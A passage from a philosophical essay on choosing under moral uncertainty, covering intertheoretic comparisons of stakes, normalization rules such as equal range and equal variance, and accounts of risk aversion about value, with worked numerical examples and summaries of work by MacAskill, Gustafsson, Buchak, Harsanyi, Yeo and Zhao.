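The same regress arises in decision theory even when the original choice involves uncertainty only about facts. Jill could wonder whether she should maximize expected utility or be more cautious, and then wonder how to settle that question. But uncertainty about facts does not start a regress by itself, even when it comes in layers. Robinson discusses a case of Shelly Kagan's in which someone responding to a mining disaster calculated the expected utilities of three plans earlier in the day. He remembers that C scored 18 and that one of A and B scored 20 and the other 2, but he has forgotten which. If he thinks A and B equally likely to be the better plan, each now has an expected utility of 11, so the ordinary rule of maximizing expected utility is enough to establish that he should choose C.

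The regress begins when someone doubts the decision rule itself. That doubt is normative even if all her other uncertainty is factual, so the regress can arise for Jill as easily as for Susan. An externalist may say that the correct decision rule applies to Jill whether or not she accepts it, just as the correct moral theory applies to Susan. But the regress gives him no reason to take Jill's uncertainty about the drugs into account while ignoring Susan's uncertainty about chimpanzees. He has to justify that difference with the objections about motivation, blame and the comparison of stakes.

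## Comparing stakes across moral theories

The most serious objection to MEC is the one about comparing stakes, because numbers can be averaged only if they share a scale. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of 9 inches and 14 degrees Celsius, which have no average.

When Jill chooses among her three drugs, her utilities for a cure, partial relief and John's death are all on a single scale, because they come from one ranking of outcomes and gambles. Suppose she thinks that partial relief for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of a cure and a 5% chance of death. If a cure has a utility of 100 and death −100, relief must have a utility of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−100) = 90. Her attitudes to gambles determine how the gaps between outcomes compare, but not the size of a unit or the position of zero, so her utilities form an interval scale. She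 could double them all or add 1,000 to each and still choose the same drug, just as the hottest day of the year is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Someone who averages over moral theories has a separate interval scale for each theory. A theory's ranking of gambles can determine that the gap between two options is three times the gap between two others, but not how a unit on its scale compares with a unit on a rival theory's scale. Doubling the numbers on every theory wouldn't change how the options rank by average, but doubling them on only one theory would double that theory's weight in the average.

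### How rescaling one theory reverses the verdict

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem with a trolley case. An agent can save five innocent people by killing one, and she divides her credence equally between classical utilitarianism and a deontological theory that forbids killing the innocent. Suppose utilitarianism assigns −1 to each death, while the deontological theory assigns −3 to killing the one person and 0 to refraining.

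| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average | Deontology, doubled | Average after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one to save five | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Let the five die | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

MEC favors killing on the first deontological scale and refraining on the second, although the two scales represent the same ranking of options and gambles. Multiplying the deontological numbers by anything above 4/3 reverses the verdict. Adding a constant to them does not change the verdict, because it moves both options' averages by the same amount. MEC therefore requires only unit comparability, whereas rules that are averse to risk across theories generally require level comparability as well.

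Makins distinguishes two sources of this difficulty, which he calls the Reference Problem and the Scale Problem. The Reference Problem is that rival theories may involve different conceptions of choiceworthiness, so their numbers measure different things. The Scale Problem is that an interval scale does not fix its unit, even when the theories share a conception. The trolley agent probably faces both problems, but someone who is sure that benefits to the worse off deserve extra weight, and unsure how much, faces only the Scale Problem.

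MacAskill and colleagues think Hedden goes too far in calling such comparisons impossible, because people make them all the time. It seems meaningful to say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if they have rights like ours than if they don't, or that Laura used to consider stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. A skeptic could answer that these remarks are only about rank. Perhaps Laura has moved stealing from just below jaywalking to just above murder on her list of wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ranks alone would not explain why it seems sensible to give up a small benefit to avoid doing something that might be gravely wrong. But that reply relies on the intuition that stakes should be weighed, which a determined skeptic will also question.

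### Common ground

An agent can sometimes find a common unit by looking for something that has the same value on both theories. Suppose she is undecided between total utilitarianism, on which only welfare matters, and a theory on which welfare and beauty both matter. She may well think of herself as sure about the value of welfare and unsure about the value of beauty. If so, a unit of welfare has the same value on both theories, and she can measure everything else against it. Susan's doubt about the chimpanzee was like this, since Anne's welfare had the same value on both hypotheses.

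A third theory can sometimes make two theories comparable even if they share no values. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Abel is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only achievement, or both, but he is sure how to weigh them against each other if both do. Suppose that on the theory with both values, the pleasure in one option is worth 100 and the achievement in another is worth 200. He can then use the same numbers in the theories that value only one of them. Tarsney defends this kind of comparison. Beth has the same doubts as Abel, but she is certain that pleasure and achievement would be incomparable if both had value, so she can't compare the theories this way. Whether two theories are comparable for an agent can therefore depend on what else she believes.

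The main weakness of the common ground approach is its narrow scope. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics don't seem to share any component that could supply a unit, and the trolley agent is undecided between theories roughly like these. Sepielli once proposed a more formal test that would have applied more widely. He suggested that if the gaps between three options stand in the same ratio on two theories, we should treat the gaps themselves as equal.

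MacAskill and colleagues show that Sepielli's rule contradicts itself. Suppose Annie and Betty have each lived for 16 years and will live nine more if saved. On one utilitarian theory, the value of a life is its length in years, so saving one of them is worth 9. On one prioritarian theory, which gives extra weight to the worse off, the value of a life is the square root of its length, so saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1. Saving both is worth twice as much as saving one on either theory. Because these ratios match, the rule equates the value of saving one person across the two theories, which makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian ones. But if the two people are 64 and would live another 17 years, saving one is worth 17 on the utilitarian theory and √81 − √64 = 1 on the prioritarian theory, so one prioritarian unit must equal 17 utilitarian ones rather than nine. Sepielli has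 since withdrawn the proposal.

Even a common unit that looks natural can have alarming results. Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness on one theory is worth the same as a unit of total happiness on the other, MEC recommends the policy unless the agent is over 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. Hedden takes this as evidence against such comparisons. MacAskill and colleagues disagree, and point to the physicist Edward Teller's suggestion that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded from this that the planet's destruction mattered less if Teller was right. Their reply defends the comparison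 but leaves open whether averaging is a sensible response to stakes of that size.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the view that every moral theory places options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, MacAskill models this scale on electric charge. The choice of coulombs or some other unit is arbitrary, but one object has more charge than another whichever unit we use. Similarly, two theories could attribute different amounts of the same quantity, choiceworthiness, to an act.

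Jennifer Carr takes a related approach in which an option's possible values don't have to come from complete moral theories. The agent has credences about how choiceworthy the option really is, and she averages the possible values, weighted by those credences. If she is 70% confident that a lie has a value of −10 and 30% confident that it has a value of −100, its expected value is −37.

On a universal scale, two theories can rank every option and gamble identically and still differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues call the theory with the higher stakes an amplified version of the other. In their example, a woman believes that everyone's welfare has value, and that her relationships give extra value to the welfare of her family and friends. She then comes to think that all human welfare is equally valuable. She might have decided that relationships add nothing, in which case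 her family's welfare is worth less than she thought. Or she might have decided that she has a morally important relationship with everyone, in which case strangers' welfare is worth more. The two new views recommend the same acts, but the first could reasonably leave her disappointed, while the second could give her a sense of connection with people she has never met. The second would also have more influence on the result when averaged with a rival theory.

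This approach treats doubt about the unit as another moral doubt, so MEC averages over it too. Suppose the trolley agent splits her 50% credence in deontology evenly between the version in which killing counts −3 and an amplified version in which it counts −9. Killing then averages 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−3) + 0.25 × (−9) = −3.5 and refraining averages −2.5, the same result as doubling deontology's original −3 to −6.

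There may be no common scale for comparing stakes across moral theories. In standard decision theory, utilities only represent a ranking of gambles, and the same may be true of the values that moral theories assign. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) grants the scale for the sake of argument but raises another problem. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support a certain ranking of options, but they give no reason to prefer one version of the theory to an amplified version that ranks options the same way and assigns higher stakes. Any division of credence between the two is therefore arbitrary, and so is the credence-weighted average of their values.

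MacAskill and colleagues think we can judge, to some extent, how plausible the different versions are. They think it would be absurd to believe a version of prioritarianism on which an extra year of life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times what it is worth on utilitarianism. That seems right, but it excludes only extreme versions. Doubling the deontological numbers changes the verdict in the trolley case, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could help a deontologist choose between the original and doubled versions.

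### Equalizing the scales

A third approach adjusts the theories' scales by a statistical rule, regardless of what the theories are about. In each choice, Lockhart would make the gap between the best and worst available options the same under every theory. He compares this to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would instead equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

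An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows how these rules work. Under one form of utilitarianism only humans count, while under another an animal's life is worth half as much as a human's. For simplicity, the example has only three options. The first two columns below use the natural scale, on which a human life has the same value under both theories.

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient, equal range | All sentient, equal variance |
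|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 | 109.1 |

The values run from 0 to 100 on the first theory and from 0 to 500 on the second, so equalizing the ranges means dividing the second theory's numbers by 5. The variances are about 2,222 and 46,667, a ratio of 21, so equalizing them means dividing by the square root of 21, or about 4.58.

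These adjustments change what the agent should do. If she gives the two theories equal credence and uses the natural scale, a human life is worth 1 on average and an animal's life 0.25, so she should trade one human life for more than four animals' lives. If the theories are given equal ranges, the averages are 0.6 and 0.05, and she should require more than twelve. If they are given equal variances, she should require more than eleven. Yet she never doubted the value of a human life, and accepting that animals might matter gave her no reason to think humans might matter less.

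MacAskill and colleagues add the example of Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people's interests, and finally of his own happiness. He would naturally say that less and less seemed to be at stake. Under a rule that equalizes the scales, his remaining values count for more each time he gives one up, until he rejects the last one and the stakes suddenly drop to zero.

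Lockhart's version also makes a choice depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose the trolley agent has 60% credence in deontology. With only two options, equalizing the ranges makes both theories' gaps the same size, so she should follow the theory she finds more credible and refrain. If she also has a button that kills all six people, pressing it scores −6 on utilitarianism and, at −3 per killing, −18 on deontology. On scales running from 0 to 1, killing one person then scores 0.8 higher than refraining on utilitarianism and only about 0.17 lower on deontology. Adding the button therefore means that she should kill the one person.

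One could avoid this by equalizing the theories over all possible options instead of the available ones. But classical utilitarianism has no best or worst possible option, so it has no range to equalize. Its variance can still exist if we assign a weight to each of the infinitely many possible options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest using the agent's most basic prior credences about options. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do today depends on the priors she once had.

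Equalizing variances can even distort how an agent responds to new evidence, as Christian Tarsney pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues. Suppose an agent has 4/9 credence in a theory on which options A, B and C are worth 20, 10 and 0. She has 5/9 credence in a second theory, on which the options have those same values if a certain factual claim is true and the reverse values if it is false. She divides that 5/9 into 2/9 for the claim being true and 3/9 for its being false, so the options' expected values on the second theory are 8, 10 and 12. Equalizing the variances scales up these small differences to match the first theory's, and C wins because the second theory is more credible. Now suppose she learns that the second theory and the claim are not both true. Adjusting in proportion, she has 4/7 credence in the first theory and 3/7 in the second. A now wins, even though she has only ruled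 out a possibility in which A was best.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively propose averaging over every combination of theory and fact at once. They reject equal variance as an account of how much is really at stake on different theories, but keep it as a fallback for theories that can't be compared. When several theories share a unit, they normalize the variance of the group as a whole against the other theories, which preserves the comparisons within it.

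### Rules that need no comparison

Other rules, including My Favorite Theory, don't need a common unit. Under a similar rule, My Favorite Option, the agent chooses the option most likely to be right, adding together her credence in every theory that favors it. Neither rule would let Susan split the vial between her two patients, because splitting it isn't best on any theory she takes seriously. Gustafsson points out that objecting to these rules for ignoring the stakes presupposes that stakes can be compared across theories.

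Both rules also depend on how we divide things up. Tracy had to follow a single theory with 2% credence over 98 similar theories with 1% each. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman had proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. Their proposal settles how to count theories, but Tracy would still follow the 2% theory. Gustafsson still thinks the objection is weak, because if the 98 theories really belong together, there must be a correct way to group theories, and My Favorite Theory can use it.

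My Favorite Option can give different verdicts depending on how options are counted. Suppose an agent is 40% confident that she should leave her money to her family and 60% confident that she should give it to charity, with 20% for each of three charities. The rule favors charity if giving to charity counts as one option, but the family if each charity counts separately. The rule can also produce cyclical preferences. Suppose the agent divides her credence equally among three theories that rank the options, from best to worst, A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In pairwise choices, A is then more likely than B to be the better option, B more likely than C, and C more likely than A. Someone who follows the rule through a series of such choices can end up with something certainly worse than she could have had.

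The case that led Gustafsson to give up My Favorite Theory also involves a series of choices, but the failure is less obvious. Suppose an agent has equal credence in theories T1 and T2. She is about to read an article with a new argument for one of them, and thinks it equally likely to support either. Afterwards she will have 0.6 credence in the theory it supports. She will then face a choice with these values:

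| | On the theory the article supports | On the other theory |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favorite Theory, she should go up whatever she reads. If T1 is true, the probability that the article will support it is (0.6 × 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. Before she reads the article, going up therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1, while going down has a value of 4. The same calculation applies if T2 is true. She can see in advance that her rule leads to a plan that is worse in expectation on both theories, without comparing a unit on T1 with a unit on T2.

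The stakes here depend on which article she reads, which may seem odd, but Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer version where an independent chance event determines the stakes. The agent could avoid the problem by committing in advance to going down. But she would then have to ignore new moral evidence, and there is no clear reason why her earlier point of view should have authority over her later one.

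My Favorite Option fails in the same case. So do equal range and equal variance if the agent applies them to the options available at each choice, because with only two options they too favor the more credible theory. MEC does not fail if the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. At a rate of one to one, she goes down both times. If a unit on T2 is worth ten on T1, she goes down when the article supports T1 and up when it supports T2. That plan has an expected value of 2.8 if T1 is true and 4.6 if T2 is true, so it is better than always going down according to one of the theories. Gustafsson concludes that MEC may be the best rule available even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

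### Theories that supply no numbers

Even an arbitrary exchange rate requires two sets of numbers, and many moral theories don't supply any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of structural diversity and credits the point to Tarsney. Kantian ethics sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, without implying that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. In commonsense morality, some wrongs are worse than others, but it is rarely specified how much worse. Makins gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which don't even rank options by how well they comply.

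If each theory at least ranks the options, the agent can treat the theories like voters. MacAskill and colleagues favor the Borda rule, which scores an option on each theory by the number of options below it minus the number above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results. Suppose she has 40% credence in a theory that ranks the options A, B, C, 35% in one that ranks them C, B, A, and 25% in one that ranks them B, C, A. A gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.35 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.4, B gets 0.5 and C gets −0.1. B wins as a compromise, whereas both "favorite" rules would have picked A. To combine rankings with theories that assign numerical values to the options, MacAskill and colleagues equalize the variance of the Borda scores and the other theories' values.

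But Borda scores don't measure value, and the rule fails in Gustafsson's case too. If the agent converts all her theories to rankings, she also loses what some of them imply about how wrong an act is. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether a theory that only ranks options could be credible. Suppose someone can give $5,000 to an effective charity, give $4,999 to it, or bomb a school. A theory that only ranks these options can put them in the right order, but it can't imply that the second is slightly worse than the first and the third vastly worse. Most theories that seem only to rank options probably contain more information than that, though not enough for exact numbers.

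The paper proposes representing such a theory by a range of numbers, much as the best answer to a question about Chile's latitude is "from 17 to 56 degrees south." If the badness of killing in the trolley case ranges from −3 to −6, killing has the higher average on some of these numbers and refraining has it on others, and there may be no fact about which average is higher. A range avoids the false precision of a single number, but it gives less guidance. If a theory only ranks options, the range has no limits, and the rules for handling it would rule out little beyond options that are worse than some alternative on at least one theory and better on none.

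Côté (2023) makes a more sweeping objection in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, arguing that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory, and that any account of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. The second conclusion would still apply if MEC were replaced with a vote or a favorite theory. A defender of MEC could respond by adding to the definition of a moral theory, for example by including a position on a universal scale, but would then have to show that such a scale exists.

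### Whether the analogy survives

The case for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike depended on there being no relevant difference between them. The need for a common unit looks like such a difference. Jill's preferences come with a single scale, while the trolley agent has to find or choose an exchange rate between moral theories.

Comparisons can also be missing when an agent is uncertain only about what will happen. Suppose a student doesn't know whether a scholarship will lead to a career in music or one in medicine, and can't say how the two lives compare. The scholarship then has no exact expected utility for her. Conversely, Susan's uncertainty is moral, but she has a common unit. The lack of a comparison prevents averaging under either kind of uncertainty, and someone who treats the two kinds alike can respond to it in the same way in both cases. In *Why Maximize Expected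 Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend MEC only for cases where it can be applied.

Still, the gap is occasional with facts and very common with moral theories, where it may also be harder to close. The student can think about what she wants from life until one career seems better. The trolley agent can't discover how wrong killing is by consulting her wishes, at least if her numbers are meant to come from the theories. Makins would let her consult them. If the numbers measure her own desires, they are as comparable as her other desires, because they all belong to one person. She could even include the Ten Commandments. But the exchange rate would then be a fact about how much she cares about each kind of wrong, not about morality.

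The difference therefore limits the argument for symmetry but doesn't defeat it. It doesn't affect Jane's choice of the risotto, and it allows a full average when theories share a value, as Susan's do. When the theories share nothing, the average depends partly on an exchange rate the agent has chosen, so she should check how much the verdict depends on that rate. In the trolley case, multiplying one theory's numbers by 1.34 changes the answer. The verdict in Baker's lying case depends much less on the rate, since the agent should tell the truth unless a Kantian point is worth less than a fifty-fifth of a utilitarian one.

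## What risk aversion means when the uncertain quantity is value

An exchange rate between theories lets an agent average their values. But even if she could compare every theory exactly, she might prefer a moderate value for certain to a gamble with a higher average value and a chance of a terrible outcome. Economists call this preference risk aversion. They usually apply the term to money, and it is harder to interpret when the uncertain quantity is value itself.

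### Two reasons to refuse the same gamble

Suppose two people each have a cup of coffee and turn down a coin toss that would leave them with two cups or none. The first loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The second would enjoy a second cup as much as her first, but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a very large possible gain. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), Lara Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this pair to distinguish two attitudes that lead to the same choice.

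If an enjoyable cup is worth one unit of value, the toss gives the first person an even chance of 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, so she does better on average by keeping her cup. The second person has an even chance of 0 or 2, which averages 1, the same as her cup is worth. Only the second person is risk-averse about value, meaning that she ranks a gamble below getting its average value for certain. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount she ranks equal to it, which for her is less than 1.

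In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), Stefánsson and Bradley retell Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he is fond of. He refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler says this is nonsense. He says he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and he refused because a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him.

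In many moral choices, diminishing value is a much less plausible explanation. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines that an avalanche has trapped ten hikers. One rescue plan has a 50% chance of saving all ten and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while another is certain to save four. Many people would choose the second plan, although the first saves five on average. It would be odd to defend this choice by claiming that the tenth life saved matters less than the first. If each life has the same value, people who prefer the safe plan are averse to risk about value.

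### Two formal accounts

The orthodox account represents both attitudes by the shape of the agent's utility function. If the function is concave, each extra unit of money, coffee or value adds less utility than the one before, and the agent is risk-averse. Suppose her utility is the square root of value. An even chance of 10 or 0 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58. A sure value of 2.5 has the same utility, so 2.5 is the gamble's certainty equivalent.

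Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a risk function, r, which determines how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much. For a gamble that yields a high value with probability p and a low value otherwise, this comes to

low + r(p) × (high − low)

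If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, the same as before. Squaring p gives the average of the worse result from two independent plays of the gamble, because both plays would yield 10 only a quarter of the time.

The two accounts agree about this gamble but can disagree when the worst outcome is good.

| Gamble | Average | Certainty equivalent, square-root utility | Certainty equivalent, r(p) = p² |
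|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 10 or 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Even chance of 100 or 90 | 95 | 94.9 | 92.5 |

The square root curve is nearly straight between 90 and 100, so the orthodox agent is almost risk-neutral about the second gamble. The risk-weighted agent gives up 2.5 units for both gambles because their spread is the same. Her theory can also include a concave utility function, so it can represent diminishing value and aversion to spread separately.

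The accounts also rest on different axioms. Orthodox theory assumes that the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), that her rankings are transitive, and that they satisfy a continuity condition, which rules out infinitely valuable outcomes. It also assumes independence: if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after each is mixed with the same chance of some third gamble. Under Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, she compares two acts by ignoring any states in which they have the same result. Buchak replaces independence and the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions, one of which restricts the sure-thing principle to acts whose results put the states in the same order from worst to best.

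The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known reason to weaken the axiom. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function is consistent with both preferences, because both choices depend on whether 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing. With r(p) = p², both preferences are possible. If $1 million is worth 100 and $5 million is worth 200, the 10% chance of $5 million scores 2 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 1.21, while the sure $1 million scores 100 and the lottery scores 99.01.

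The economist Matthew Rabin proved another awkward consequence of concave utility. If someone who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. An agent with r(p) = p² and no diminishing value also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

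Defenders of orthodox theory can try to account for Allais's choices by describing the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million includes regret, so it may be worse than just winning nothing. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if outcomes can be redescribed freely, the theory no longer rules anything out. Stefánsson and Bradley propose a third account, in which people have desires about chances as well as outcomes. Someone might care more about reducing a 1% chance of ruin to zero than about reducing a 90% chance to 89%. On their view, risk aversion is among an agent's desires, whereas in Buchak's theory it is part of how the agent combines them.

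### Whether value has a measure of its own

These accounts assume that we can know how valuable outcomes are before asking how someone feels about gambling on them. We might doubt this because Jill's utility for partial relief came from ranking it equal to a 95% chance of a cure. Relief may be 95% of the way from death to a cure in value, or it may be 90% of the way, with her caution accounting for the rest. Her choices among gambles fit both descriptions. If we define value as the number derived from those choices, an agent who maximizes expected utility can't be risk-averse about value, because the numbers already include any caution she shows.

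In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, the goodness of an outcome is a weighted sum of the utilities revealed by people's choices among gambles. He took this to support utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilitarians add up well-being, and that Harsanyi had not shown that these utilities measure it. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the objection with two outcomes. In one, two people each have a well-being of 5. In the other, one has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is the same, so utilitarianism ranks the outcomes equally. But if utility is the square root of well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one. Harsanyi's sum would then favor the equal outcome, and utilitarianism would be false.

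John Weymark added that expected utility theory represents only a ranking. We could replace the utilities with their squares, change the formula for combining them and still represent the same preferences, so the fact that Harsanyi's formula is a sum may have no moral significance. Harsanyi held to his view and accused Sen of a "cumbersome camouflage operation" in which he used the utilities to choose policies but refused to call them welfare. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he also stressed that the theory leaves out any pleasure or displeasure people take in gambling itself. This answers the worry that a love of gambling might distort the utilities, but it doesn't answer Sen's objection, because someone can want to avoid a bad result without having any feelings about gambling.

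Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a more formal defense of Harsanyi. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has an independent measure of well-being and ranks certain outcomes by its sum. They assume she can extend this ranking to gambles while satisfying the axioms of expected utility and respecting unanimous individual preferences. If people's well-being can vary independently enough, her measure must match the utilities revealed by gambles, apart from the choice of units and zero points. The proof works because only straight-line functions turn one sum into another in the required way. A utilitarian who thinks people can be cautious about their own well-being would have to give up the assumption about gambles. But her view gives her a reason to reject it, so the theorem doesn't show that she is mistaken.

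Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the two sides were mostly disagreeing about a word. She compares "well-being" to "size" in a warehouse full of cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but one that is "twice as big" might have twice the width, surface area or volume. She thinks utilitarians' talk about amounts of well-being was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise by using gambles.

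Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several other ways of making it precise that don't use gambles, including counting the smallest noticeable improvements in pleasure and asking how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another. We could also rank changes directly. If going from A to B is as great an improvement as going from B to C, then B is halfway between A and C in value. Each method has its own assumptions. Adding up years, for example, assumes that extra years don't become less valuable as a life gets longer.

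If Greaves is right, whether people should be risk-averse about value depends partly on how we choose to measure value. In the hikers' case, there is a natural measure. If we hold, on moral grounds, that each life saved has the same value however many others are saved, then saving ten is worth ten times as much as saving one. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to gambles, so preferring the safe plan is genuine risk aversion about value. Choiceworthiness is less straightforward, because when we derive a theory's numbers from how it ranks gambles, the theory is automatically neutral about risk to its own choiceworthiness, even if it is very cautious about lives.

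### Risk-averse moral theories

A moral theory can be cautious about gambles without being incoherent, since theories that agree about outcomes can still disagree about gambles. A cautious theory might use a concave function of the number of lives saved, or Buchak's formula. Either way, its caution is part of its moral content, so a rule that averages over theories includes that caution when it counts the theory's verdict.

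Yeo describes reasons for adopting a risk-averse moral theory, or a risk-seeking one, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*. Ralph Keeney suggested that we may have a duty to guard against the worst outcome. Buchak has argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should err on the side of caution. But Frances Kamm's work suggests that solidarity might require us to gamble, giving everyone a significant chance of survival rather than saving only some for certain.

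Yeo also tested what people think. In the first study, 400 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk read about either a rescue or a poison gas leak. In the rescue, 50 people are stranded on an island. A captain can either attempt a plan with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none, or save 45 for certain, chosen by lottery. Other participants saw a version with a 10% chance of saving all 50, or five saved for certain. The gas case had the same numbers but involved exposing people to harm. Participants said whether they were morally required to choose the gamble (which Yeo counted as risk-seeking), required to choose the sure option (risk-averse), or permitted to choose either (risk-neutral).

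About half of the participants failed an attention check, leaving 98 usable answers for the rescue and 103 for the gas leak. Risk aversion was the least popular answer in both cases, though neither distribution differed significantly from an even three-way split (p = 0.065 and p = 0.081). A second study recruited another 400 people and asked about a single person's remaining years of life. A poisoned stranger could receive an antidote with a 90% chance of giving him ten more years, or one that was certain to give him nine. The 97 usable answers were split almost evenly (p = 0.585). In the matching harm case, with 92 usable answers, significantly more people were risk-neutral (p = 0.001). Yeo found no sign in either study that answers depended on whether the gamble had a 90% or a 10% chance of success.

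These samples are small, and failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Still, the results make it hard to claim that caution is common sense. Earlier experiments had suggested that people are cautious. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. But most people preferred the gamble when the same options were described in terms of deaths, and David Mandel later found that this reversal disappeared when the descriptions specified everyone's fate. In a 2019 conference poster, *Moral Decisions Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong adapted Allais's choices and similar gambles to saving lives and treating illness. They reported aversion to risk and uncertainty similar to what people show with money, though their abstract gives no sample size or figures.

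Yeo asked what people were required to do, whereas many earlier studies asked which option participants preferred, and this may explain some of the difference. Yeo also measured benefits in lives and years, so the results don't show whether a cautious participant dislikes spread or thinks additional lives or years matter less.

These experiments all test attitudes to empirical risk. The participants didn't know who would survive, but nothing in the scenarios made them unsure how much survival was worth. A test of attitudes to normative risk would have to fix the outcomes and vary the participants' credences in different value hypotheses, as in Susan's case, where she knows what her drug will do for Anne and Charlotte. The experiments don't show whether someone who prefers the sure rescue would be equally cautious about Susan's choice.

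### The long run

Intuitions about cases like the hikers are therefore divided. Zhao thinks almost everyone should maximize expected moral value even if moderate caution is permissible. But Zhao points out that people confuse utility with value when they make the familiar argument that expected utility theory requires this.

Zhao's own argument appeals to long series of decisions. Imagine that 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them, and the other is certain to save 400. If health agencies face a hundred independent decisions like this, always choosing the gamble saves 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for always choosing the safe response. The chance that always gambling saves no more people than that is about 2.8%. The gamble's average advantage grows in proportion to the number of decisions, but the typical deviation from the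 average grows only with the square root of that number.

Far fewer than a hundred decisions are enough to change a cautious agent's mind. With square-root utility, she prefers the safe response when there are one or two decisions like this and the risky policy when there are three. With r(p) = p², she switches at eight. The general result Zhao relies on covers series of different decisions, as long as they are independent and no single decision's stakes swamp the rest. It excludes only agents whose aversion to losses grows exponentially or faster. One such agent would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

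Zhao's argument that a cautious agent should gamble today depends on showing that the agent should choose each option as part of a series. Zhao offers two reasons. First, if the agent prefers a lifetime of maximizing expected value to a lifetime of playing safe, it would be irrational for her to play safe every time and end up with the life she likes less. Second, if everyone would prefer that everyone followed the risky policy, someone who plays safe is making an exception for herself.

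Neither reason covers every case. Zhao concedes that the first may not give someone near the end of her life a reason to gamble, since she may have too few decisions left for the risks to even out. The same goes for someone whose whole series of decisions depends on one enormous one. The second reason appeals to what everyone should do, but one could object that an agent can't control how others choose and may still prefer that her own choice be safe, whatever they do.

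On Buchak's permissive view, people can rationally differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. This is compatible with Zhao's claim about long series, which an agent with r(p) = p², for example, accepts. Buchak's view and Zhao's differ on whether her preference over the series should settle what she does in a single case. Buchak's view has its own problems with series of choices. The most widely discussed objection to theories that drop independence is that they can lead an agent to make a plan and then want to abandon it, even though she has learned nothing unexpected. Zhao's advice to stick to the best plan would prevent this, but with the drawback that what she ought to do now would depend on what she decided earlier.

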